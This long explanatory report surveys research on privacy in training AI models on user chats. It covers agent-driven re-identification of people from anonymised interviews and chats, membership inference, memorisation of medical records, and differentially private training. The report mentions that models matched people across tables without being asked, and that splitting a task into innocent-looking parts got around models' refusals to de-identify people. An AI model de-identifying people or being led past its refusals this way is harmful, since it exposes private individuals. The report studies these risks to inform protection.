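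But a group's small size alone doesn't determine whether it loses more accuracy under private training. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that the minority group didn't always lose more. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) divided one set of photographs into small groups in two different ways. The group sizes were similar, but the small groups had a large accuracy gap under only one of the divisions.

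This is likely because some small groups resemble everyone else. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues that how atypical an example is matters more than how rare it is. Left-handed children are a minority, but a model can learn to help them with fractions from right-handed children's chats, though it can't learn about ports that way.

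### Where privacy and usefulness come apart

For rare users, then, the details that identify them are largely the same ones that make their data useful. Ellie's port and infusions help to identify her, and a good answer depends on them. The same is true of official statistics. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) looks at people whose combination of age and sex is unique on their block. If their data were deleted, the tables that would have contained their answers would reveal nothing about their race or ethnicity.

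Not every detail that identifies a patient is useful to learn from. Ellie's school and her part in the play identify her but don't improve the medical advice, so a developer can remove them and lose little.

A model can also learn what many patients have in common without depending on any one of them. Feldman's analysis of private learning shows how, and Assylbekov and Takhanov find that this part of the analysis doesn't rely on the faulty step. Suppose a kind of case has ten equally likely answers, and the rest of the data doesn't help to choose between them. Without an example, a model is right 10% of the time. With one example and ε = 1, it can be right at most 27% of the time (e × 10%). Two examples raise the limit to 73%, and three raise it to 90%.

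If the developer protects single conversations, three of Ellie's chats are enough to raise the limit to 90%, and the model may then depend heavily on her. Raising it that far takes three different children if the developer protects people instead. In practice it would probably take many more, because the limit is only the most that privacy permits, and their data must also outweigh the noise.

*VaultGemma* (2025) shows that private training can work for a whole language model. Google trained the billion-weight model entirely under differential privacy, but reports that it still performs worse than models trained without that protection.

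More chats from the same few children may not substitute for more children. *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (2023) explains that, in theory, very few users can be enough if each supplies enough examples. But such results typically assume that everyone's examples come from the same distribution, and Ellie's 40 chats resemble one another far more than they resemble another child's. When Chua and colleagues tried a leading algorithm that relies on this assumption, they concluded that the assumption may be too restrictive for real data.

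Whether a model can learn about a condition privately therefore depends on how many people with the condition contribute their chats. Crohn's disease is common enough that a large developer could probably find thousands of patients among its users. If only a dozen children in a country have a condition, the developer may be unable to learn what those children need without relying heavily on individual children's chats.

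## Experiments that re-identify people from anonymised conversations

In 2006 the internet company AOL published a large set of its users' search histories, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon traced one history to a woman in Georgia, partly from her searches for local services and for people who shared her surname.

The AOL search histories can still be used to identify people twenty years after their release. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in a CV, then picked 40 others that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. They gave these to an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and could search the web. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because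 the researchers chose the 40 histories for their repeated clues, the rate among AOL users in general can't be inferred from this result. But it suggests that someone could use a 12-year-old's chats to identify her at 32.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2024) showed that language models can also infer unstated traits, such as location, occupation and income, from what people write. Each trait narrows the pool of people who could have written the text, but someone still has to link the traits to a name. Several experiments in 2026 tested that last step.

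### Naming people from interviews and chats

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI system had held with professionals, 125 of them scientists, about using AI at work. Anthropic had first removed some identifying details. As in chatbot logs, the AI asks follow-up questions and people answer with details they hadn't volunteered.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out the 24 scientists who seemed to be discussing published work, and then had an agent look for the publications. The agent found the right publication for six of them. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of these publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with eight authors only narrows the search to eight people.

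In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Their agent offered names for 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of those names to be right. Those nine are 27% of the scientists they tried and 7% of all 125. Neither team had the true identities, so they compared each interview with the published work by hand. Ko and colleagues also identified six scientists, but can't tell whether they are the same six that Li identified.

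When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills.

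Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. A first pass produced 124 confident answers, but in 60 of these the agent had only found Anthropic's dataset online. Wen and Li reran the promising cases and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repetition filters out lucky guesses, but not mistakes the agent makes every time. The match rate was higher among scientists than in the general workforce, and only three of the 125 creative professionals had a match.

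The test closest to an ordinary chatbot log is much smaller. Ko and colleagues started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from an internal group of at most 12 people. They selected 30 conversations with private content, masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave the whole batch to an agent with web access. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining a rough location, an employer, a research topic, clues about publications, and the timing of career events, none of which identified the person alone.

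The agent didn't have a list of the 12 to choose from, so this was more impressive than a one-in-twelve guess. But the researchers had no record of who had written which chat, so they could only check that the named person was in the group. One success isn't enough to estimate how often the method works, and this person had a public career that the agent could find. Most of the other conversations led only to a broad group of candidates.

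### AgentDoxx: 822 people with known identities

Researchers need to know who each speaker is to measure accurately how often re-identification succeeds. Wen and Li therefore built AgentDoxx, a collection of 822 invented interviews about real people. They found the people on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users say who they are and take questions. A model extracted facts about each person from web pages the person had linked to, then wrote an interview in which that person discusses using AI at work. The researchers removed the names and reviewed the transcripts for other direct identifiers. Thirty people then tried to tell the invented interviews from Anthropic's real ones, and did no better than chance.

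The researchers tested 15 configurations of AI models, most of them with web search, and blocked search results from r/IAmA itself. The best five each named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of those five ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching for misuse.

These figures are generous in one respect, because an answer counted as correct if any name in it was right. However, for six of the configurations, keeping only the names that the model had marked as high-confidence raised precision, the share of names that were right, from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker with a thousand transcripts could therefore discard the doubtful answers and still have many names left.

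With web search turned off, three of the models still named 15% to 28% of the people, using only what they had learned in training.

Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 of the interviews, drawn only from those in which at least one of 12 configurations had already succeeded.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average success across 12 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
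| Mask names, places and similar identifiers | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask them, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Redact passages that a specially trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After ordinary masking, at least one configuration still named the right person in 85.3% of the sample. One model, Kimi K3, reached that rate alone, so an attacker wouldn't have needed all twelve. The sample left out everyone the configurations had failed to find, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate for all 822 people or for people in general.

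Masking did so little because most of the clues were in ordinary words, like the lighthouse keeper in Ellie's chat.

False facts worked better, and stopped every configuration from re-identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. In other cases, models flagged the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still gave the right name. False facts can also spoil the data for training. If a developer changed Ellie's infusion to a daily tablet, a model might learn the wrong advice about a missed dose.

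AgentDoxx probably overstates how easy people are to find. A model wrote its interviews using facts from public web pages, with instructions to include as many as would fit naturally. By contrast, most of what Ellie tells a chatbot has never been on a web page.

### Linking a chat to someone's earlier chats

Naming a stranger from one conversation is hard, but recognising someone can be much easier if the attacker already has that person's earlier conversations, because the attacker then only has to compare the texts.

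*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) examines services that pass prompts to an AI company without revealing who sent them. The company still sees the text, so if the sender has also used its chatbot under their own name, it may be able to link the anonymous prompts to that account.

The PromptAnonBench benchmark contains more than 175,000 real conversations. The WildChat collection supplied 172,509 of them, from 25,357 users, and SWE-Chat supplied 3,989 conversations between 146 software developers and coding agents. The texts are short, and half of the WildChat conversations contain 45 words or fewer from the user.

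The researchers sorted each collection by date and treated the latest quarter as anonymous and the earlier conversations as the company's identified records. In the simplest attack, software compared the conversations by meaning and assigned each anonymous conversation to the person with the most similar identified one, unless none was similar enough.

With recent records, the attacks linked at least one conversation to the right person for about 50% to 75% of the coding users and up to about 10% of the WildChat users. Random guessing reached no more than 5% and 1%, respectively. There were only about 30 coding users to find, so 75% is about 22 people. There were between 500 and 1,500 WildChat users to find, so 10% is 50 to 150 people.

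Those rates come with a 10% false acceptance rate, meaning that for one in ten people who had no earlier records, the attack wrongly assigned at least one conversation to somebody else. If a company tried this on 1,000 WildChat users it already knew and 1,000 it didn't, it would correctly link about 100 of the first group but also link about 100 of the second group to the wrong person. A company might accept that many errors when targeting advertisements, but they would be too many for someone trying to prove who wrote a message.

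The coding users had almost four times as many conversations each, which gave the attacks more chances to make the one correct link needed to count as a success. They probably also wrote about the same project for weeks. Conversations with a chronically ill child who keeps returning to the same illness and hospital might be similarly easy to link, though Pham and colleagues didn't test this. The attacks were generally less successful on older records, but one correct WildChat link joined two conversations five months apart, from more than 40,000 candidates.

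Rewriting the prompts barely reduced re-identification. One tool made everything formal, and another replaced names, employers and places with placeholders and removed emoji, catchphrases and odd punctuation, but neither changed what the person was talking about. The researchers also tried a differentially private method that replaced text word by word. Its formal guarantee was extremely weak, with ε at 100 for every word. Although it made the conversations unintelligible, the attacks still linked about 40% to 50% of the coding users.

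These results matter for chats that a developer keeps after disconnecting them from an account, as Google does with chats its reviewers have seen. If the developer still holds the rest of the user's history, it may be able to reconnect some of those chats to the user. PromptAnonBench doesn't show that any company does this.

Lermen and colleagues linked accounts on different websites and made far fewer mistakes. They took the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people, which show real names, and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. They found 45.1% of them at 99% precision, meaning one answer in a hundred was wrong. A method adapted from Narayanan and Shmatikov's work on Netflix ratings found 0.1%.

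All of these people had openly linked their two accounts before the researchers removed the links and names, so they may have been less guarded than people who want to stay anonymous. To avoid this bias, the researchers also split Reddit users' histories in two, with a one-year gap between the halves. At 99% precision, they could rejoin about a third of the histories from among 10,000 candidates. This test has a different bias, because two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would.

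Users who had mentioned more of the same films in both places were much easier to re-identify. Using only Reddit comments about films, the researchers identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90% precision.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Experiment | What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists' interviews that mentioned published work; the web | Publication found for 6 (25%) |
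| Lermen and colleagues, interviews | 33 scientists' interviews about past research; the web | 9 named (27%) |
| Wen and Li, real interviews | All 1,250 interviews; the web | 43 matched (3.4%) |
| Wen and Li, AgentDoxx | 822 invented interviews based on public web pages; the web | 47–48% named by the best systems |
| Ko and colleagues, ChatGPT | 30 conversations from a group of at most 12; the web | 1 person named |
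| Pham and colleagues, coding | Earlier conversations of about 30 people | 50–75% linked at least once |
| Pham and colleagues, WildChat | Earlier conversations of 500 to 1,500 people | Up to about 10% linked at least once |
| Lermen and colleagues, forum accounts | 987 LinkedIn profiles; 89,000 candidate accounts | 45% matched at 99% precision |

Much of the difference between these rates comes from who was tested. Li's 25% would be 5% if the count included every scientist in the dataset. The 3.4% covers everyone who took part, including teachers and office workers, and many of them said nothing that a search engine could connect to a name.

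The attacker's starting point matters just as much. In the last three rows, the attacker already had a file on each person and only had to pick the right one. In the web-search experiments, the attacker had to find the person first, and most failures happened at that step. In AgentDoxx, once a person's name had appeared in the search results, the models gave the right answer 91.2% of the time, but even with the best configuration the name appeared for only 53.3% of the interviews.

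A findable record that matches what a person says helps an attacker more than the person's fame does. In AgentDoxx, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors on average, but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a university, a research field and a list of publications together identify one professor, while dozens of actors share a film's credits. The actors' interviews also contained fewer of the facts on their web pages.

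Most children have no publications or professional profiles, so a stranger with a search agent should usually find them harder to identify than a scientist. That depends partly on what adults post about them. If Ellie's school puts the cast list of the Year 7 play on its website, anyone can look up who played the lighthouse keeper. A local news story about a fundraiser for the hospital could also link her name to her illness.

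A wrong identification can also hurt someone. When the AgentDoxx models had the right person in their search results but gave another answer, they named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. At a school, this could mean attaching Ellie's diagnosis to the girl who played the lighthouse keeper the year before.

### Clinical notes and psychiatric cases

Experiments on medical records test the re-identification of patients more directly. US health organisations can de-identify a record under HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and dates of birth. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what remains after software removes these identifiers, using 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at a New York hospital system.

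The researchers first trained a small language model to predict six facts from a redacted note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note. They then searched a database of all the patients for those who matched the predictions, and picked one of them at random.

With the most successful settings, the attack had a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient, equivalent to about 58 of the roughly 17,000 patients in the test. Guessing the most common value for each fact had a 0.0091% chance, equivalent to one or two patients.

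The experiment helps the attacker by assuming they have the full list of patients, which a stranger wouldn't have unless someone had leaked it. But it also hinders them by relying on six broad facts and ignoring the rest of the note once it has predicted them. A person could use a detail such as "fell from a horse while judging a dressage competition" to choose between matching patients, instead of picking one at random.

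The researchers also measured how well a model could predict a patient's borough, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 82.8 with the full notes, 78.4 with the redacted notes and 58.6 with the diagnosis alone. Redaction removed little of the information about where patients lived. Jiang and colleagues conclude that perfect de-identification of detailed clinical text is impossible because the medical content itself helps identify the patient. This may be true, but 58.6 is only a little better than guessing, and a New York borough can contain more than two million people. If a patient has a common illness, a diagnosis with few other details may reveal almost nothing about who they are.

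Whether 0.34% is acceptable depends on who bears the risk. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a 9% threshold that Ontario's privacy commissioner has used for re-identification risk. The average in the New York experiment is far below that, but it could include a patient with a very rare disease whose own risk is close to 100%. The paper instead proposes testing each document separately. A simulated attacker lists the people who might be the patient, and the hospital withholds or further redacts the document if the list is too short.

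All of this assumes that the redaction software catches the identifiers it looks for. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports that one tool, trained on a standard set of medical records, found only 39% of the names in a collection of nursing notes. Simpler dictionary-based tools found 97%. A developer therefore can't assume that a tool with an excellent score on hospital letters will work on a patient's messages. The published scores may also be too high, since *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that were missed by both the software and the answer keys used to grade it.

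Psychiatric histories are harder to disguise, because the events of someone's life are part of the illness. In *Anonpsy*, Lim and Kim (2026) tried rewriting them with a system that breaks a case into symptoms, treatments and events, and records how these relate in time and cause. The system changes the patient's age and the circumstances of each episode, then writes a new account that keeps the order and the medical logic. It might replace the play in Ellie's chat with a swimming gala but keep the clash with her infusion.

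Five psychiatrists compared ten rewritten cases with the originals and rated the risk of re-identification from 1 to 5. The new system averaged 1.54, compared with 2.80 for a language model that rewrote the text directly with instructions to change identifying details. The only case that two psychiatrists rated 3 involved Lyme disease. They explained that clinicians often refer to a case by its rare diagnosis, so changing the story around it wouldn't hide the patient. In a separate test on ten cases, psychiatrists made diagnoses about as accurately from the rewritten versions as from the originals, although a test of that size could miss a moderate loss of accuracy.

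These ratings measured how recognisable a case seemed, and nobody tried to identify a patient. The cases came from a published textbook, where clinicians had written them up as coherent stories. A transcript of a therapy session, with its repetitions and half-finished sentences, might be harder to rewrite and easier to recognise. Lim and Kim warn that short, fragmentary notes may not contain enough information for their system.

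None of these experiments reports a success rate for children or disabled people, and none uses recordings of speech. The figures for scientists, programmers and hospital patients may not apply to these groups. A child may have fewer public records than a scientist, but unusual spelling or speech can identify someone even without such records. Pham and colleagues note that images and audio could also identify people, but that the available collections of chatbot conversations contain only text.

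### Who could do it

The developer is best placed to re-identify people because it has their accounts, their earlier conversations and often the originals of the chats it has masked. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) describes how someone with the original collection can trace a redacted document by searching for phrases from it. A search for "lighthouse keeper" in the company's stored chats might find Ellie in seconds, as long as her mother hasn't deleted the original. Removing the account number from the training copy mainly protects Ellie from people who can't run that search.

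A contractor who grades chats may see only one conversation, perhaps with a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user. Contractors have less to compare it with, but they can search the web, and Li's results suggest that an attempt needn't cost more than a coffee. They might also identify someone without intending to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with exactly one person in common and asked ordinary business questions about them. Without being asked to, Claude 4.5 matched the person across the tables in 77% of cases, and GPT-5 in 13%.

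An instruction to protect privacy cut those figures to 7% and zero. When Wen and Li added a similar instruction, the models often withheld the name, but in 37% of those cases it had already appeared in their search results, so anyone who could read the search records could see it. Li also found that breaking the task into innocent-looking parts can get around a model's refusals.

Someone who buys or steals a large dataset can try to identify everyone in it, rather than one particular person, and keep only the confident matches. Lermen and colleagues simulated a search in which only one person in 10,000 had a matching account. Their method still found about 9% of those people, with 90% of its matches correct. A dataset that keeps each user's chats together under a code would make this easier. Even without such a code, Pham and colleagues could partly sort anonymous chats by author. On a scale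 where 1 is perfect, their groupings of WildChat conversations scored about 0.4 to 0.5, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines.

These experiments don't test whether relatives or classmates could identify a speaker, although these may be the people a child or patient most wants to hide a conversation from. They wouldn't need an agent or a database to do it. A father in a custody dispute would recognise his daughter's account of a weekend at his flat, and a carer would know which resident asks about the same bus every morning. But people this close to the speaker are unlikely to see a developer's training data unless it leaks or one of them works as a reviewer.

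## Experiments on what trained models retain about individuals

Anyone with an account can question a chatbot to look for traces of its training data. Researchers use three kinds of test to find out what can be learned from a model about the people in that data.

An extraction test checks whether a model reproduces its training text. The tester types the beginning of a record and compares the model's continuation with the original. If the tester typed "My next infusion is on the day of" and the model added "the Year 7 play, and I'm the lighthouse keeper", part of Ellie's chat would have leaked.

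Membership inference is a way to test whether a developer trained a model on a particular record, and it requires having the whole record. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so an unusually high probability is a clue. Ellie's mother could try this if she had kept a copy of the chat.

In attribute inference, someone who knows a few facts about a particular person tries to learn another fact about them. A classmate who knows that Ellie played the lighthouse keeper and often misses school might try to learn what illness she has.

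### Reproducing training text

By 2021, researchers had shown that language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word. *Fragments to Facts* (Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues, 2025) credits this early work with also finding that larger models memorise more and that models are more likely to memorise records repeated during training.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that commercial models still reproduce passages of books almost word for word. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so they only counted passages so long and so close to the original that memorisation was by far the most likely explanation. Ellie's chat may be less likely to be memorised, because it appears only once in the training data, while a popular book probably appears many times. OpenAI says its models keep no copies of their training data, but that doesn't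 rule out such leaks. *VaultGemma* points out that a model can generate a memorised passage without containing a copy of it.

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on patients. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, a finished model with 8 billion weights, by training it further on a smaller set of examples, 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's first suggested diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%.

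The researchers then gave the model the opening of a record and checked whether its answer matched the original for at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words).

| Opening supplied | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0% | 2.3% |
| 100 tokens | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 300 tokens | 4.2% | 23.8% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

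The middle column shows how often a model matches records it hasn't trained on, presumably because hospital notes are full of stock phrases. Without this comparison, a tester would mistake some of those phrases for memorised patient records. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses 2,000 emails from outside the training data for the same purpose. It first excludes emails that quote news articles, since the model might have seen those articles elsewhere.

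Across 10,000 responses, the fine-tuned Yale model reproduced 3,192 identifiers from the records. About 69% were dates or ages, and 901 were names, some of which may have been doctors'. The researchers read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 98 sensitive details that standard lists of identifiers don't cover, including 19 histories of substance use or similar problems.

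The hospital records still contained names, so a model trained by a developer that filtered its data before training should output fewer of them. It would still output many of the 98 other details. But a tester who can supply the first 500 tokens of a record, roughly 400 words, already knows a lot about the patient.

### Inferring a fact from a few others

An outsider is more likely to know a few facts about someone than the first page of their medical record. Rosenblatt and colleagues tested this situation on models they had fine-tuned to summarise doctor-patient conversations. After they dropped conversations without medical terms, 948 remained for training.

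Their simplest method compares two models. One trained on the patient's conversation, and the other, called a shadow model, trained on similar conversations without it. The tester tells both models what is already known and calculates

score = P(new fact | known facts, first model) / P(new fact | known facts, shadow model)

If the first model gives "hypothyroidism" a probability of 0.004 and the shadow model gives it 0.001, the score is 4. A high score suggests that the fact was in the patient's conversation. In one case, the tester knew about a patient's anxiety disorder, arthritis, migraines and a nerve problem in the foot, and correctly inferred that the patient also had hypothyroidism.

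With the threshold set so that the test wrongly accepted 2% of false facts, it found between 2.9% and 9.5% of the true ones, depending on the model. Guessing would have found 2%. On Llama 3, the test found 17.5% of the facts that appeared only once in the training data, but 2.5% of the more common ones, which fits the theory that models have to memorise rare cases. A second method, which corrects for conditions that often occur together, did better on common facts than on rare ones, but a tester can choose whichever method suits the target.

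Even at 17.5%, a classmate couldn't diagnose Ellie with any confidence. If the classmate tested 1,000 possible facts and 20 were true, the test would flag three or four of the true ones, along with about 20 false ones.

The test may also reveal less about particular patients than it seems to. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of the known facts with wrong ones, the results barely changed. The false facts came from conversations outside the training data, so the test may work partly by detecting that a medical term appeared somewhere in training, without linking it to the right person.

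### Are patients with rare conditions more exposed?

The MIT-led study *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested for memorization in EHRMamba2, a model that predicts the next entries in a hospital record. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records, and takes codes for diagnoses, drugs and lab tests as input instead of sentences.

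The researchers took part of a patient's record, removed any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and had the model generate many continuations. They flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. The table gives the number of patients correctly flagged and their share of all patients with that kind of condition.

| What the tester knew | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
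|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 6 (0.4%) | 49 (2.3%) | 8 (0.4%) |
| First 20 codes | 8 (0.6%) | 41 (2.4%) | 11 (0.7%) |
| First 50 codes | 23 (1.8%) | 162 (8.4%) | 202 (11.4%) |

With 50 codes, between 41% and 72% of the flags were right, depending on the condition. But a correct prediction doesn't necessarily come from memory. The model predicted HIV for one patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, as a good doctor might. It's harder to explain why it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls.

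Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and ran the model again to test whether its prediction came from memorising that patient or from a general medical pattern. If the model had memorised one 48-year-old, the prediction should disappear at 47 or 49. In the two cases they describe in detail, the prediction stayed much the same at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern. The method caught memorisation that they had planted in a toy model. It could still miss memorisation that depends on an unusual sequence of codes in a patient's record, because changing the age leaves that sequence intact.

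For rare conditions, the researchers gave the model a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two of these prompts worried them, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode. Both diagnoses already point to the sensitive condition the researchers were testing for, so a tester who knew them would learn little. The model also revealed nothing about patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the data, even when the tester had 50 codes.

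Other research suggests that patients with rare conditions are more exposed, although this study doesn't show that. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) cites studies of medical models in which memorisation depended on how rare and distinctive a record was. Rosenblatt and colleagues also found the most leakage for facts that appeared once.

The difference may come from how the tests work. Tonekaboni and colleagues counted what the model generated, and it generates rare codes less often than they occur in real records. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared probabilities. Training on Ellie's chat could raise the probability that a model links the lighthouse keeper to Crohn's disease a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A tester who reads a few hundred answers would probably miss this increase, but one who can see the probabilities might notice it immediately.

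### Telling whether a developer used a record

De-identification doesn't prevent membership inference, because the test uses the whole text, not just the names. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this in *De-identification is not always enough* (2024) on a program that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. They had trained it on 8,066 de-identified summaries from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIT-led team's data.

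The tester has the patient's original note, removes the identifiers, feeds the note to the program and looks at how confident its predictions are. The test flagged training notes at a rate 47 percentage points higher than it wrongly flagged other notes. Flagging 70% of the training notes and 23% of the others, for example, would give that difference. The test's AUC, the chance that it scores a random training note above a random other note, was 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5.

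This is close to a worst case, since the tester learned to recognise training notes by running the program itself on notes already known to be in or out of its training set. Shorter notes and a smaller training set reduced the 47-point gap to 36, but also made the program worse at assigning codes. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 write artificial notes from key phrases in the real ones, and trained the program on those instead. The gap was still 32 to 35 points, compared with 37 for the same number of real notes of the same length.

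Someone who already has a patient's note can read the diagnosis in it, so they would learn from this test only that the developer used the note. That would mostly matter if the patient had refused permission, so the patient may have more use for the test than a stranger does. Ellie's mother could use it to check whether a company had ignored her opt-out, although a test that wrongly flags 23% of unused records would be weak evidence.

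Membership inference would probably be weaker still on a large chatbot. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known tests on language models with up to a billion weights. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that individual records become harder to detect as models grow and train on more data with fewer repetitions. Newer tests therefore combine evidence from many records, which might make Ellie's 40 chats easier to detect together than any one of them alone.

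A negative result doesn't prove that a model is safe. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no significant difference between 10,000 patients inside and outside the training data, even with long stretches of their records. But *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that a standard form of membership test can substantially underestimate what a model leaks.

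### Removing duplicates, names and records

Removing duplicates from the training data mainly prevents models from memorising text that many documents share. Li and colleagues at Yale examined 400 passages that Meditron, a medical language model, had reproduced from clinical guidelines, and 192 of them contained the same website disclaimer. Deleting the copies should prevent much of this memorisation, but it can't protect a chat that appears only once.

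A developer can also train on the data fewer times. Rosenblatt and colleagues' attacks worked less well after one pass than after ten or more. But in the Yale experiment, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, and diagnoses kept improving until the seventh, so stopping early enough to limit memorisation would have meant worse diagnoses.

Filtering keeps a name out of the model only if the software finds it. In the 200 Yale responses that people checked by hand, the software had missed 30 identifiers, though 23 of them were only the patient's gender. Filtering also didn't stop Sarkar and colleagues' membership test.

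If a parent withdraws permission later, the developer could try unlearning the child's data and use membership inference to check whether it worked. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that the risk to minorities is higher than it appears. An average could easily hide this risk. If a method removes the traces of 999 homework chats but leaves those of one child's chat, its average result will look nearly perfect.

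Training the model on something else doesn't erase what it has memorised. When Li and colleagues at Yale fine-tuned Meditron on medical exam questions, it still reproduced most of the same passages from its earlier training. A developer can retrain without the record or delete the model, as regulators have sometimes ordered, but both are expensive.

### Differentially private training in practice

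Google's VaultGemma is still the main test of whether differential privacy can protect a whole language model. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, May 2026) described it as the only public language model trained with differential privacy from the start.

Google took about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of the passages, even when Google counted near-copies that differed by up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some.

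Differential privacy's guarantee covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. With VaultGemma's ε of 2 and a negligible δ, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of records not used in training can correctly flag at most 7.4% of the records that were used (e² × 1%).

But a "record" here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For all seven copies together, the factor rises from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which rules out almost nothing. Reassurance about such documents therefore comes from the successful extraction test rather than the formal guarantee.

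Privacy protection also makes VaultGemma much worse at answering factual questions. It scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Google says its overall usefulness is about the same as that of non-private models from five years earlier.

A language model trained with differential privacy often makes up facts, as well as leaving out those it failed to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim. On average, 39.5% of the claims by VaultGemma, a differentially private model, were right, compared with 50.4% for the ordinary model. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, even though it was released before the articles used to check the claims were written. A made-up answer could be worse than no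 answer for a patient asking how two medicines interact.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, to test how often each fact had to appear for the model to learn it. Without privacy, once per pass through the data was enough. With ε at 30, it took 60 times per pass, and with ε at 13 or below, the model learned nothing even at that rate. These thresholds probably depend heavily on the experiment's small scale, since VaultGemma, trained on vastly more data, did learn some facts with ε at 2. Still, the results fit the theory that private training makes rare conditions hard to learn.

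Private fine-tuning on conversations has a similar problem. When Rosenblatt and colleagues tried it on their doctor-patient conversations with ε at 3, their simplest attack did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.51, although a stronger one trained on labelled examples reached 0.64. But the model also learned much less. It gained less than a third of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning by one measure of summary quality, and about a seventh by another.

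### What small groups lose

The first experiments on this question used older and simpler models. In 2019, *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* reported that a gender classifier trained with differential privacy was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and that the gap was smaller without differential privacy. In one experiment in the 2020 paper *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, differential privacy lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 on an underrepresented one. Not every dataset in the paper showed a larger loss for minorities.

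In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar and colleagues tested differentially private training on medical models that classified X-rays or predicted which patients would die. The privacy protection greatly reduced accuracy, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the private models' predictions.

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that membership tests worked better on minority groups in every dataset. Differential privacy reliably reduced this privacy risk, but could badly damage accuracy for the same groups.

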